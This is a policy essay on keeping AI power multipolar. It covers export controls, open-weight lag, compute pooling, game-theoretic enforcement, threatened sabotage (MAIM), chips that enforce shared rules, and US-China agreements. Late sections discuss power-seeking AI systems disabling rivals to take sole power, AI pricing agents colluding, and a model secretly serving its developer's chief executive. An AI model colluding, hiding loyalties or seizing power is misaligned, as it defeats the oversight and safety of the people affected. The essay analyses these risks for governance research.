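ChinaTalk estimates that each tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops will delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The rule would therefore have to stop more than half of the rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the title. The gap in capability should be smaller than the gap in compute, because Chinese developers can train on American models' outputs (distillation) or might steal the models.

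This rivalry affects third countries. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, in an attempt to stop diversion to China, though American-owned buyers get easier terms. It also rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many chips most countries could buy.

Whether export controls help restrain abuse depends on which country one fears. They make it harder for the Chinese government to use AI to coerce others or surveil its own people. They also make it harder for anyone to resist the US government, and they reduce the spread of computing power that would keep an American lead from growing.

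### What a four-month lag means

Open-weight models are the main way in which frontier capability spreads without the leader's continuing permission. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of them were about four months behind the best closed models. Four months sounds short, but its importance depends on how fast models improve. If capability doubles every T months, a lag of L months leaves the follower behind by a factor of

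2^(L/T).

If capability doubles every four months, open-weight developers who are four months behind the leader trail it by a factor of 2. If capability doubled every month, the same lag would be a factor of 16. If the leader's model could complete 32-hour tasks, theirs could complete 16-hour tasks in the first case and 2-hour tasks in the second. A lag that is tolerable today could therefore become dangerous during a burst of automated research, even if open-weight developers stayed exactly four months behind.

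Developers of open models might not keep up, because they also need many chips and must decide whether to publish each new model.

Two countries with the same model are still unequal if one has much more compute. The United States has seven times as much compute as China on Epoch AI's figures, so it can run about seven times as many copies of the same model. A country with that advantage could give each of its systems more time to think, test far more software for flaws or operate far more drones. Open weights help most where a few copies of a good model are enough.

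### Requiring companies to share

Buterin proposes making diffusion compulsory. His examples include the European Union's requirement that phones charge through a standard USB-C port, bans on contracts that stop employees from joining competitors, and "copyleft" licences, which oblige anyone who distributes software built on shared code to share their own. He suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are, with no tax if the maker publishes the technology. He also wants people to be able to connect new products to a dominant company's service without the company's consent, which the writer Cory Doctorow calls adversarial interoperability.

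Interoperability would make losing a supplier less damaging. If a hospital could move its records, instructions and AI agents to another developer's model in a day, its current supplier would gain little by threatening to cut it off. But this requires other models that are nearly as good, and an interoperability rule doesn't produce them by itself.

Compulsory sharing would reduce profits for the leading companies and their shareholders. The public might be worse off too, if companies invested less in research because they expected to have to share. The government of the leading country could block sharing most easily, and it has a reason to, since it would be giving away its own advantage. The European Union could impose sharing on companies that sell there, but those companies could withdraw their best models, and the US government could retaliate with tariffs.

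In the 2:1 example, the lead grows if 5% of the gap is closed each year and shrinks if 10% is. Compulsory sharing could plausibly produce a similar increase in how fast the knowledge gap closes, but it would not change the gap in chips.

Publishing weights voluntarily faces fewer obstacles, because it takes only one willing developer. That developer gives up revenue from selling the model, so it needs another source of income, such as a cloud business or funding from a state that sees an advantage in weakening the leader's hold on the market. Its government could forbid publication, perhaps with good reason, since published weights also reach people who want to do harm. Open weights could keep the gap in models to a few months, which is probably a smaller gap than any other measure could achieve quickly.

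### Public compute

Governments can also buy compute and let people use it. The National AI Research Resource gives American researchers access to computing power, and CNAS wants Congress to spend much more on it because rising chip prices may shut scientists out.

Taxpayers would pay for this, and a legislature could refuse to fund it or later cut its budget. The amounts are small compared with private spending. Segal puts all US government spending on AI research outside defence at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. In the third quarter of 2026, the five largest American owners of compute invested that much roughly every 32 hours.

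Public compute would therefore close almost none of the gap between poles. It could still let universities test companies' claims and find flaws the companies have missed, as long as the government running it does not choose which questions researchers may study.

### Laboratories run by middle powers

Several middle powers could pool their money to buy computing power, much as European countries did to found the physics laboratory CERN in 1954. The European Union has made a start. In 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips.

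The five gigafactories would be large for a research project, but together they would still be a small pole in a multipolar AI world. They would have fewer chips than Google's supplier Broadcom shipped to Google in one quarter. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. Delays would make the gigafactories even smaller by comparison, because the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months.

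The European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and India could together afford a much bigger effort. Matching the average spending of the five American companies in that quarter would take about $46 billion a quarter, or $184 billion a year, which is around half a percent of the group's combined output. If the group kept this up and could buy the chips, it might eventually own about as much compute as the average company among the five. That is roughly a seventh of the world's total, a significant share but still behind the leaders.

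Buying the chips would be difficult because the United States could refuse export licences and manufacturers could serve existing customers first. The members could also block the project by arguing over where to put the data centres and whose companies should get the contracts. Businesses that switched from American models would face what Chatham House calls a "sovereignty premium", since the local alternative might be less capable and less well tested.

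The group's best protection might be its members' role in the chip supply chain. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the fast memory, and the United States needs both. A coalition that agreed to defend its members' access to computing power could threaten to withhold these supplies if a member were cut off, which gives it more leverage than its share of computing power suggests. Liu and Turobov find that national AI strategies tend to mention visible things such as language models and investment but omit materials, packaging and networking hardware. Governments that overlook those parts of the supply chain may not know how much leverage they have.

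### Shared ownership on the model of Intelsat

Other countries could own part of the leading project instead of building a rival to it. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have suggested Intelsat as a model. The United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded it in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. Members paid for the satellites and owned shares according to how much they used them. The American member, Comsat, began with 61%, and its share fell to about a quarter by the 1980s as more countries joined. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped each member at 40% of the votes on the governing board.

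An AI project on these lines would spread the cost among its members and, depending on its charter, could close nearly the whole gap between them. The leader could not easily shut the others out if each member held a copy of the model and enough chips to run it, but members with only votes and a right to use the service would be relying on permission again. Washington restricted Symphonie partly to protect Intelsat from competition, so shared ownership of Intelsat did not stop its strongest member from limiting what its partners could build for themselves.

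The leading power could block the project by declining to share. In 1964 the United States had strong reasons to share, because an international telephone call needs a ground station at each end and American satellites were of little use without foreign partners. An AI leader needs other countries less, though it might want their money, electricity or chip-making equipment. It might also share to stop them from backing a competitor. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. China would probably respond similarly to an American-led AI project.

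## Enforcing shared rules among rivals

Shared ownership of an AI project protects the smaller owners only if the largest one keeps its promises, and no court could make the United States or China keep theirs. Limits on training, bans on weapons and promises to share models all face the same problem. Rivals can try to solve it in three ways. They can enforce the rules themselves by retaliating against anyone who breaks them. They can set up a common body, such as an international agency, to judge breaches and punish them. Or they can use technology that makes breaches impossible or reveals them early enough for the others to respond.

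### When an agreement enforces itself

An agreement is self-enforcing when each party keeps it because they would lose more than they gain by breaking it. Game theorists model this as a game that two players repeat indefinitely. In each round, both players get R if they both keep the rule and P if they both break it. A player who breaks it while the other keeps it gets T, where T > R > P. Players value each round δ times as much as the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient players.

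Suppose the rival takes L rounds to notice the cheating and then stops complying for good. The cheater gets T for L rounds and P ever after. Averaged over all rounds, with later ones counting for less, compliance is worth R and cheating is worth

(1 − δ^L) × T + δ^L × P.

Compliance is therefore at least as good as cheating when

δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. A rival that notices a violation after one round can deter any player whose δ is at least 0.5. If the rival takes four rounds to notice, δ must be at least 0.84.

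δ falls if the players are impatient, and also if they expect the game to end. Suppose a round lasts three months and a ruler sees a 10% chance each quarter that new technology will make the agreement irrelevant. Then δ cannot be above 0.9, and the rival has to notice cheating within six quarters. Fast progress in AI can therefore weaken an agreement even if monitoring gets no worse.

Rivals can make cheating less attractive by linking AI to something else they value. If a cheater also lost trade worth 1 a round, P would fall to 0 and the δ needed for L = 4 would drop from 0.84 to 0.80. The United States and China have some scope for this because they held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). But such a link also means that a quarrel over tariffs could end the talks on AI.

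Permanent retaliation is harsher than most governments would want, because one false alarm would end the agreement. A year's suspension would let the agreement survive mistakes. But it would also deter cheating less, so governments would have to care more about the future benefits of cooperating for the agreement to hold.

### When one breach is enough

All of this assumes that the victim can still retaliate. A cheater that wins a decisive advantage can prevent that. Let q be the chance that cheating wins such an advantage before the rival responds, and suppose the winner goes on getting 5 a round. With the same payoffs as before, the condition becomes

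δ^L ≥ 0.5 / (1 − q).

| Chance that the breach wins a decisive advantage | δ needed if the rival notices after one round | δ needed if it notices after four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 50% or more | No δ is high enough | No δ is high enough |

Patience stops helping because a patient ruler, who worries more about future punishment, also cares more about being in charge for good.

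Aarne and Petrie reach a more hopeful result by including the risk that an AI race ends in disaster for both sides, through war, misuse or loss of control over the AI. They give the existing balance of power a value of 1, and give both disaster and losing the race a value of 0. Let U be the value of winning, c the chance of disaster, and w the chance that whoever breaks the agreement first goes on to win if disaster doesn't strike. The agreement holds when

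U × (1 − c) × w < 1.

If U is 1.5 and c is 10%, it holds as long as w is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie think that quick detection could keep w under that figure. If c is above 1 − 1/U, which is a third in this example, breaking the agreement never pays. (Their appendix gives this cut-off as 1/U, but that does not follow from their own inequality.)

The result depends heavily on U, which Aarne and Petrie set at 1.5 as a compromise. U would be near 1 for a state that was content with what it had, and between 2 and 10 for one that always wanted more territory and resources. If U is 3 and c is 10%, the agreement fails even when breaking it first gives no advantage. The model is therefore reassuring about rulers who have little interest in dominating others, but they are not the ones who most need restraining.

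### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A power that could not punish a rival after the rival had won might try to stop it from winning. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make this idea central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

1. A state that is close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it.
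2. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds.
3. They have the means. Spies can spoil a training run, hackers can attack a data centre or its power supply, and missiles can destroy either.
4. A state that expects this will not make an open bid for dominance.

One proposal is for states to make clear which steps would provoke which response, and to build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

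The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres and Gladstone AI's findings on sabotage give the third premise some support. But damaging some data centres is easier than reliably stopping a project. With the earlier payoffs of 5 for winning, 3 for holding back and 1 for being stopped, the threat deters only if the rival has a better than even chance of stopping the project. The rival has to notice the project in time, decide to act and succeed. If each of these has an 80% chance, the rival stops the project 51% of the time, which is barely enough. At 70% each, the figure is 34%. A project can also restart. If its owner gets two attempts and the rival has a 51% chance of stopping each, at least one succeeds 74% of the time.

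Critics have attacked most of these steps. In 2025 Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued that mutual sabotage lacks what made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and retaliation would be devastating, but nobody knows exactly when an AI project becomes intolerable or how long an attack would delay it. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thought rivals would struggle to see the danger coming, especially if it came from better algorithms, which don't show up in satellite photographs. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also doubted the nuclear analogy, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, while mutual sabotage requires a state to strike first, which could start a war.

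Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence has never needed perfect information or perfectly clear red lines. States can reduce uncertainty by telling one another what they would not tolerate, above all the full automation of AI research. Spies can also learn a lot about a project that employs many people. They also argued that the alternatives are worse, since a treaty with no threat behind it may not hold.

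The reply answers the complaint about unclear lines fairly well, since nuclear powers have long lived with unclear lines, but it is less convincing on the worry about starting a war. American leaders in the early 1960s and Soviet leaders in 1969 considered attacking China's young nuclear programme, and both decided against it. States have been more willing to attack weaker countries, with mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began a larger programme in secret.

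Even if MAIM works, it restrains only bids for dominance and protects only states that can sabotage a rival's AI. It does not stop a government from using a surveillance system on its own people, because no rival would risk a war to disable it. A strong pole could also abuse weaker countries by threatening or sabotaging their defensive AI and calling it deterrence.

### Chips that enforce rules

Sabotage has to be ready before a rival finishes its project, whereas hardware could stop the forbidden work from running at all. In flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), a sealed-chip design by Petrie and Aarne's group, a second processor could block the training of a model above an agreed size unless the model passed certain safety tests. Petrie and colleagues say anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set these rules.

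Aarne and Petrie suggest several "balance of power guarantees", meant to keep one state from getting too far ahead.

- **Caps on each model.** Chips would limit the compute, data or size of any model. This is relatively feasible, but better methods would go on improving what a capped model can do, and a state with more chips could use them to look for such methods.
- **Caps on total compute.** Each state would limit its data centres. This needs only chip tracking, without flexHEGs.
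- **Shared models.** The leader would have to give others access to its best models. A flexHEG chip could run a shared model privately without letting the recipient copy it or remove its safeguards, and the developer could not withdraw it later. Access to someone else's model would then be much less insecure than it is now.
- **Mutual vetoes.** Each bloc could switch off much of the other's AI compute. Aarne and Petrie do not expect either to do so often. The point is to let the weaker bloc bargain for a slowdown or for shared technology, much as the threat of sabotage might, but without the explosions.

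A leading state would much rather promise only that its AI would not threaten others, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie call this a "sovereignty guarantee". They warn that a state which accepts one may be hopelessly behind by the time somebody invents a threat that the promise did not cover. That state would do better to bargain for a balance of power while it still has leverage.

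Rules on the chips would need updating as AI changed. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a few major states or blocs act as approvers, and all of them must sign any change. Each version of the rules expires after a period such as three months, so nobody can keep running an old one. If the approvers cannot all agree on a new version, a majority can extend the current one. Without that option, an approver that had secretly freed its own chips from the system could shut down its rivals' chips by refusing to sign a new version.

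This danger is one reason Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if chips only reported breaches than if they blocked them. If China caught the United States cheating under a reporting agreement, it could drop the limits itself the same day, whereas under a blocking agreement it would first have to unlock its own chips while the United States pulled ahead. Blocking is better only if a few hours of cheating could win a decisive advantage, which Aarne and Petrie do not find plausible at present.

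Most of the technology for enforcing shared rules through AI chips does not exist yet. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues reported that Nvidia already sold chips that could encrypt their work and prove some facts about it, but not for jobs spread over several chips. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would handle those jobs too, and Amazon was working on encrypting traffic between its servers. Open-source security components such as OpenTitan and Caliptra were available. But no one had built a sealed case that rival states trusted, or a processor that could apply shared rules to large training runs. No group of states operates a shared signing system for AI chips, and the millions of chips already in use would not be covered by one.

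Getting rivals to trust a secure chip may be as hard as building one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two hostile blocs could each supply a processor for the chip, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed. They also suggest putting one bloc's case inside the other's. If security added 5% to the cost of a chip, these measures might raise the added cost to 10%. Other countries could trust such a chip as long as the two blocs did not collude.

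### Signatures from three bodies

In *d/acc*, Buterin proposes a simpler lock that would stop industrial AI chips from working unless they received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would serve every chip in the world, so nobody could authorise one device without authorising all of them. *d/acc* describes this as a way to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI began to look catastrophically dangerous. Buterin would turn to it only if he became convinced that making people legally liable for harm was not enough.

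The all-or-nothing design cleverly protects against abuse by the keyholders, who could not use the lock to punish one country or silence one company. For the same reason, they could not use it against a single pole that was abusing its power without also shutting down everyone resisting that pole.

Each of the three bodies can also stop the system alone. Suppose each has one chance in a thousand of failing to sign in a given week because of a hack, a strike or a political quarrel. The chance of at least one unintended shutdown in a year is then 1 − 0.999^156, or about 14%. Requiring any two signatures would reduce the chance to about one in 6,000, but it would then take two bodies to stop a dangerous project. Military chips are also a problem. Buterin thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and notes that governments exempt their own forces from safety rules by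 default.

### An international agency

Someone would have to approve the chip designs, watch the factories and decide which chips the rules covered. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to do this, with a representative of each major bloc present at every facility. They leave punishment to the member states.

Nuclear inspection works in much the same way. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a breach to the UN Security Council but cannot punish one, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a response. The agency found North Korea in breach of its obligations in 1993. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

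In 1946, the United States proposed a much stronger system, the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and no state could have used its veto to escape punishment. The United States would have given up its own bombs only once the system was running. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it would have had to accept inspection and majority votes by America's allies while America kept its monopoly. A country behind in AI could easily see a similar offer the same way.

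The World Trade Organization shows that a body can enforce rules without any force of its own. Its panels judge disputes, and it can authorise the injured country to impose tariffs in return. But the system depends on its members to keep it running. The United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few were left to hear a case. A losing country can now stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing, because there are no judges to hear the appeal.

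The political outlook for an AI agency is poor. President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Restraining the enforcer

An agency with enough force of its own to overrule the United States and China would have a decisive advantage over everyone. The world would no longer be multipolar, and nobody could restrain the agency. Madison described the same problem with governments, which have to be strong enough to control the governed but must also be made to control themselves.

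Giving members a veto is the most obvious safeguard. Suppose five approvers vote independently, and each has a 30% chance of supporting an abusive rule and a 90% chance of supporting a necessary one.

| Approvals required | Chance that the abusive rule passes | Chance that the needed rule passes |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 16% | 99% |
| Four of five | 3% | 92% |
| Five of five | 0.2% | 59% |

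Requiring unanimity stops almost all abusive rules but also blocks needed ones two times in five. Aarne and Petrie point out that the party least worried about a risk would then decide how much of it everyone takes. They still expect major powers to insist on a veto, because a majority could otherwise write rules that slow one country's chips.

Governments do not vote independently, however. Prussia, Russia and Austria could each have vetoed the partition of Poland, but they agreed to it because each gained. Since a veto protects only those who hold one, five governments might willingly approve a rule that made it harder for exiles and dissidents to run their own AI models.

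Splitting the keys to AI chips among several parties can help, but much depends on what happens when the keyholders disagree. Under Buterin's scheme, every body must sign for the chips to run, so a single refusal stops them. Aarne and Petrie consider operating licences that need a signature from only one of several major states, so a chip stops only if all of them refuse. Buterin's scheme is better for halting a dangerous technology in an emergency. The licences make it much harder to use the system against one user or country, but they would also let any keyholder protect an ally that was breaking the rules.

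Aarne and Petrie would also limit the rules to genuine threats to international security and to specialised AI chips, leaving personal phones and computers alone. They suggest that chips could always allow small computations and approved models, a permanent baseline they compare to a bill of rights. Only this safeguard directly protects people from their own governments, and Aarne and Petrie expect it to be very hard to build into early versions.

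A mandate that exists only on paper is easier to stretch. In 2011 the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and the NATO campaign that followed helped to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Russia and China had let the resolution pass, but later cited Libya when they vetoed resolutions on Syria. If an AI agency stretched its mandate in this way, its members might well refuse to cooperate the next time, even if the threat was real.

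### What the powers have agreed so far

China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, agreed in May 2026 to hold a formal dialogue on governing AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). After a summit in Washington in September, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence".

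The United States and China have not said which AI incidents they would report to each other. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggested one likely case was an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

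Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also held the separate session promised for November. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when negotiations would start.

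Bessent was more specific about military AI, saying the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it or what would count as a major operation, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

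Such a rule could prevent a machine from starting a war by mistake, if commanders do more than approve whatever the machine recommends. It would hardly restrain a ruler, because the only human being it requires could be the ruler himself.

The American companies' main commitment is the White House accord of September 2026, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised four layers of control: monitoring their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The companies are to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord creates no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

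According to the accord's text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), these controls are meant to ensure that the technology "behaves as intended". That test works well for accidents but poorly for abuse, because a model that secretly served a company's chief executive would be behaving as he intended. An independent board committee might detect this if its members were independent enough and the auditors looked for hidden loyalties. Although the president signed the accord, it does not limit what the government may do with the models. It says that it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law later.

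The European Union has gone furthest in giving a common body real powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use the EU's AI Act to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, test the models and order changes. It can also take a model off the EU market or fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mainly concern the safety of models, but the Act also bans some abuses outright, including harmful social scoring and predicting that someone will commit a crime based purely on a profile of them. Those bans would cover a good part of what the authorities did in Xinjiang. However, the Act exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it doesn't apply to what the Chinese and US governments do at home.

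### Rules for accidents and rules for abuse

| Rule | Accidents | External abuse | Internal abuse | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | Yes | Only if it also covers deliberate attacks | No | Nothing specified |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Yes | Very little | No | Nothing specified |
| White House accord | Yes | No | A little, through auditors and boards | Damage to the company's reputation |
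| EU AI Act | Yes | No | Partly, through its bans | Fines or removal from the market |
| Threatened sabotage (MAIM) | Partly, by deterring reckless projects | Yes, for poles able to carry it out | No | An attack on the project |
| Caps, sharing or vetoes built into chips (proposed) | Yes | Yes, by limiting a lead | Very little | The chip refuses, or rivals retaliate |
| Buterin's weekly signatures (proposed) | Yes | No | No | Every industrial chip stops |

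Rivals find rules against accidents easier to accept because an accident could hurt both of them. Aarne and Petrie's agreement also depends on this shared danger, and a larger risk of disaster makes it more stable. Rules against external abuse ask the stronger power to give up an advantage, and it will want something in return. Rules against internal abuse are even harder to agree on because they would restrain the governments negotiating them, and each government can keep its freedom at home by not trying to limit the other's.

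The two governments could in principle extend the understanding they reached in Shenzhen to abuse of power within each country. They could promise each other to divide command of their military robots among many officers, an idea from Forethought. Neither has offered this, and it would be as hard to verify as other limits on military AI.

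## How the five conditions help and hinder one another

Four of the five conditions mainly restrain external abuse. Rules are one of the four, because governments rarely accept rules that limit what they do at home. Only rulers' need for people strongly restrains internal abuse, and none of the five reliably restrains collusion.

| Condition | External abuse | Internal abuse | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
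| Cheap defence | Yes, for whoever has it | Only if households and small groups can use it; otherwise it also protects the abuser | Partly, if a victim can hold out against several attackers |
| Mutual knowledge of capabilities | Yes, by giving rivals time to respond | A little, through exposure | No, and it can help colluders check on one another |
| Rulers' need for people | A little, since soldiers can refuse to fight abroad | Yes, strongly | Very little |
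| Roughly equal compute | Yes, by limiting the leader's advantage | No | Partly, by leaving no easy victim |
| Enforcement of shared rules | Yes, if cheating costs more than it gains | Very little | Only if the likely victims have a say in the rules |

If rulers stopped needing people, the other four conditions could all hold while every government did as it liked with its own citizens.

### Three poles and a partition

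Suppose three poles, A, B and C, hold 50, 30 and 20 units of power, and an attacker needs at least three times the defender's strength to win. The table gives the attackers' advantage for this division of power and two others.

| Units held by A, B and C | A against C | A against B | A and B against C | A and C against B | B and C against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 4 | 2.3 | 1 |
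| 60, 25, 15 | 4 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Equal thirds | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 units, A cannot take C alone because its advantage is only 2.5 to 1. A and B can take C together because their combined advantage is 4 to 1. No other attack would succeed. C therefore stays independent unless A and B agree to divide it, as Poland's neighbours agreed to divide Poland.

When defence takes fewer resources than attack, B can more safely agree to help partition C. Even if A kept everything it took from C, it would have 70 units to B's 30, or 2.3 to 1, which would not be enough to conquer B.

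If attackers need only 2 to 1, A can take C without B's help and would then have 70 units, enough to take B as well. This gives B a strong reason to defend C, and their combined strength equals A's. Easier attack therefore puts C in more danger from A but makes B a more willing ally. C should not rely on this too much, since Qin's neighbours had the same reason to combine and mostly fought one another.

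Greater inequality has a similar effect. If attackers again need a 3 to 1 advantage but A, B and C have shares of 60, 25 and 15, A can take C without help and would then have just enough power to take B. A and C together could also take B, so there are now two possible victims of collusion instead of one.

With equal shares, no pole can conquer another alone, and any two outnumber the third by only 2 to 1. That protects all three if attackers need 3 to 1 but not if they need 2 to 1. In general, if attackers need *k* times the defender's strength, a pole is safe from all the others combined when its share of the total is above

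1/(*k* + 1).

When *k* is 3, a pole needs more than 25%, so at most three poles can be safe in this way at once. Five poles could all be safe only if *k* were above 4. Adding poles spreads power more widely, but each pole must then be able to defend itself against the rest with fewer resources.

The example treats power as a single quantity and assumes that allies can combine theirs perfectly, but real allies distrust one another and may quarrel over the spoils. A weak state could also deter much stronger states with a few nuclear missiles that would survive an attack. Still, whatever the exact numbers, a defence that is good enough against one attacker may not be enough against two.

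Modest improvements in defence could also leave both states in a rivalry worse off if attack starts out far ahead. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can then deter attacks with few weapons. As attack becomes easier, their welfare falls but eventually rises again. The model covers the welfare of states, which may differ a great deal from that of the people they rule.

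### When securing one condition weakens another

Wide access to AI limits any one pole's lead, but it is dangerous while attack is easy. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the general problem in his vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that, at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from doing terrible things, the world cannot reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause destruction even if it badly harmed them too. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery.

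The more groups hold a dangerous capability, the greater the risk that at least one uses it catastrophically. Suppose each holder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year. If five poles hold the capability, the yearly risk is about 0.05%. If 10,000 independent groups hold it, the risk is about 63%. Defences that stopped 99% of attempts would reduce the risk from 10,000 groups to about 1%. It is therefore much safer to spread a capability after building defences against it than before.

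This objection applies more to access for everyone than to equal access among a few poles. But Buterin's standard of multipolarity, which gives each person several options, needs something closer to access for everyone. Keeping a capability among the poles doesn't remove the danger entirely, either. Bostrom also described technologies that give powerful states both the means and a reason to cause devastation, for instance by making it safe to strike first.

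Bostrom's remedies were much stronger policing within countries and much stronger government above them. He imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and he recognised how badly a government could abuse it. A ruler with such a system would need very few informants. A world authority able to impose it on great powers would also raise the problem of who could restrain that authority. If his hypothesis is true, some protection against catastrophe may require weakening protection against tyranny.

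Mutual knowledge creates a different conflict, because it helps colluders as well as honest treaty partners check whether the other side has kept the agreement. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using AI agents that set prices in a simulated market. Two patient agents with equal access to market data kept prices about 22% above the competitive level. When one of them had less data on its competitor's past prices, the figure fell to 7%. Poles that open their data centres to one another might likewise find it easier to sustain a secret agreement to divide the world, although price-fixing is a much simpler form of cooperation.

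### The lag-attack-defence model

The three-pole example leaves out timing. Timing is central to *The polarity problem*, a draft paper in which the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the first AI system able to disable its rivals would end up alone. They write about AI systems that seek power for themselves, but much of their reasoning also applies to states and companies. Three of the four parameters in their model decide the outcome.

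- **Attack time (AT)** is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time (DT)** is how long its rival needs to prepare a defence.
- **Lag time (LT)** is how far the rival is behind the leader.

A leader that attacks as soon as it can will end up alone if

AT < LT + DT.

Suppose the rival is four months behind, which was roughly the gap between the best open-weight and closed models in May 2026, and needs one month to prepare its defence. The leader wins if it can attack within five months. The rival could therefore lose even if it is several times faster at defending than the leader is at attacking. The fourth parameter, takeoff time, is how long each system takes to become capable enough to attack or defend. It does not affect the outcome because the model assumes it is the same for both systems.

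Equal compute reduces the lag, and better defensive technology reduces defence time. A leader may also choose not to attack. With the payoffs from the sabotage example (5 for winning, 3 for holding back and 1 for failing), it will attack only if its chance of success is above 50%. If sanctions and retaliation lowered the payoff for failing to −5, that chance would have to be above 80%. Enforcement can compensate for weak defence in this way.

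More rivals make it harder for the leader to seize sole power. If the leader had an independent 80% chance of disabling each rival, it would have only a 33% chance of disabling all five. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that more AI projects would also make it harder for humanity to avoid building dangerous systems, or to detect and disable them.

The most surprising recommendation is to keep rivals unsure which of them is ahead. Suppose an attack takes four months, a defence takes one, and one of two powers is six months ahead. If the leader knows it is ahead and attacks, it will succeed, because its attack will be ready in four months and its rival's defence in seven (the six-month lag plus one). An attack by the power behind would fail, because it would be ready in ten months and the leader's defence in one. A power that thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind can therefore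 expect a 50% chance of success. It might also be about to suffer an attack, which gives it another reason to defend.

This seems to contradict the idea that rivals should know what the others can do. It follows from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's assumption that the AI systems cannot make bargains and keep them. Political scientists usually expect information to prevent wars because rivals who agree on who would win can settle without fighting. If nobody can enforce the settlement, a rival that learns it is ahead may be more likely to attack. The benefit of mutual knowledge therefore depends on the enforcement condition. Uncertainty can also do harm, as when the United States built many more missiles because it feared a Soviet lead.

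Goldstein's later paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* allows for bargaining, which his earlier work assumed away. He argues that a war between AI systems and people is especially likely to come from bad information or promises that neither side can trust. One reason is that AI capabilities are hard to measure, which would also be a problem for rival governments.

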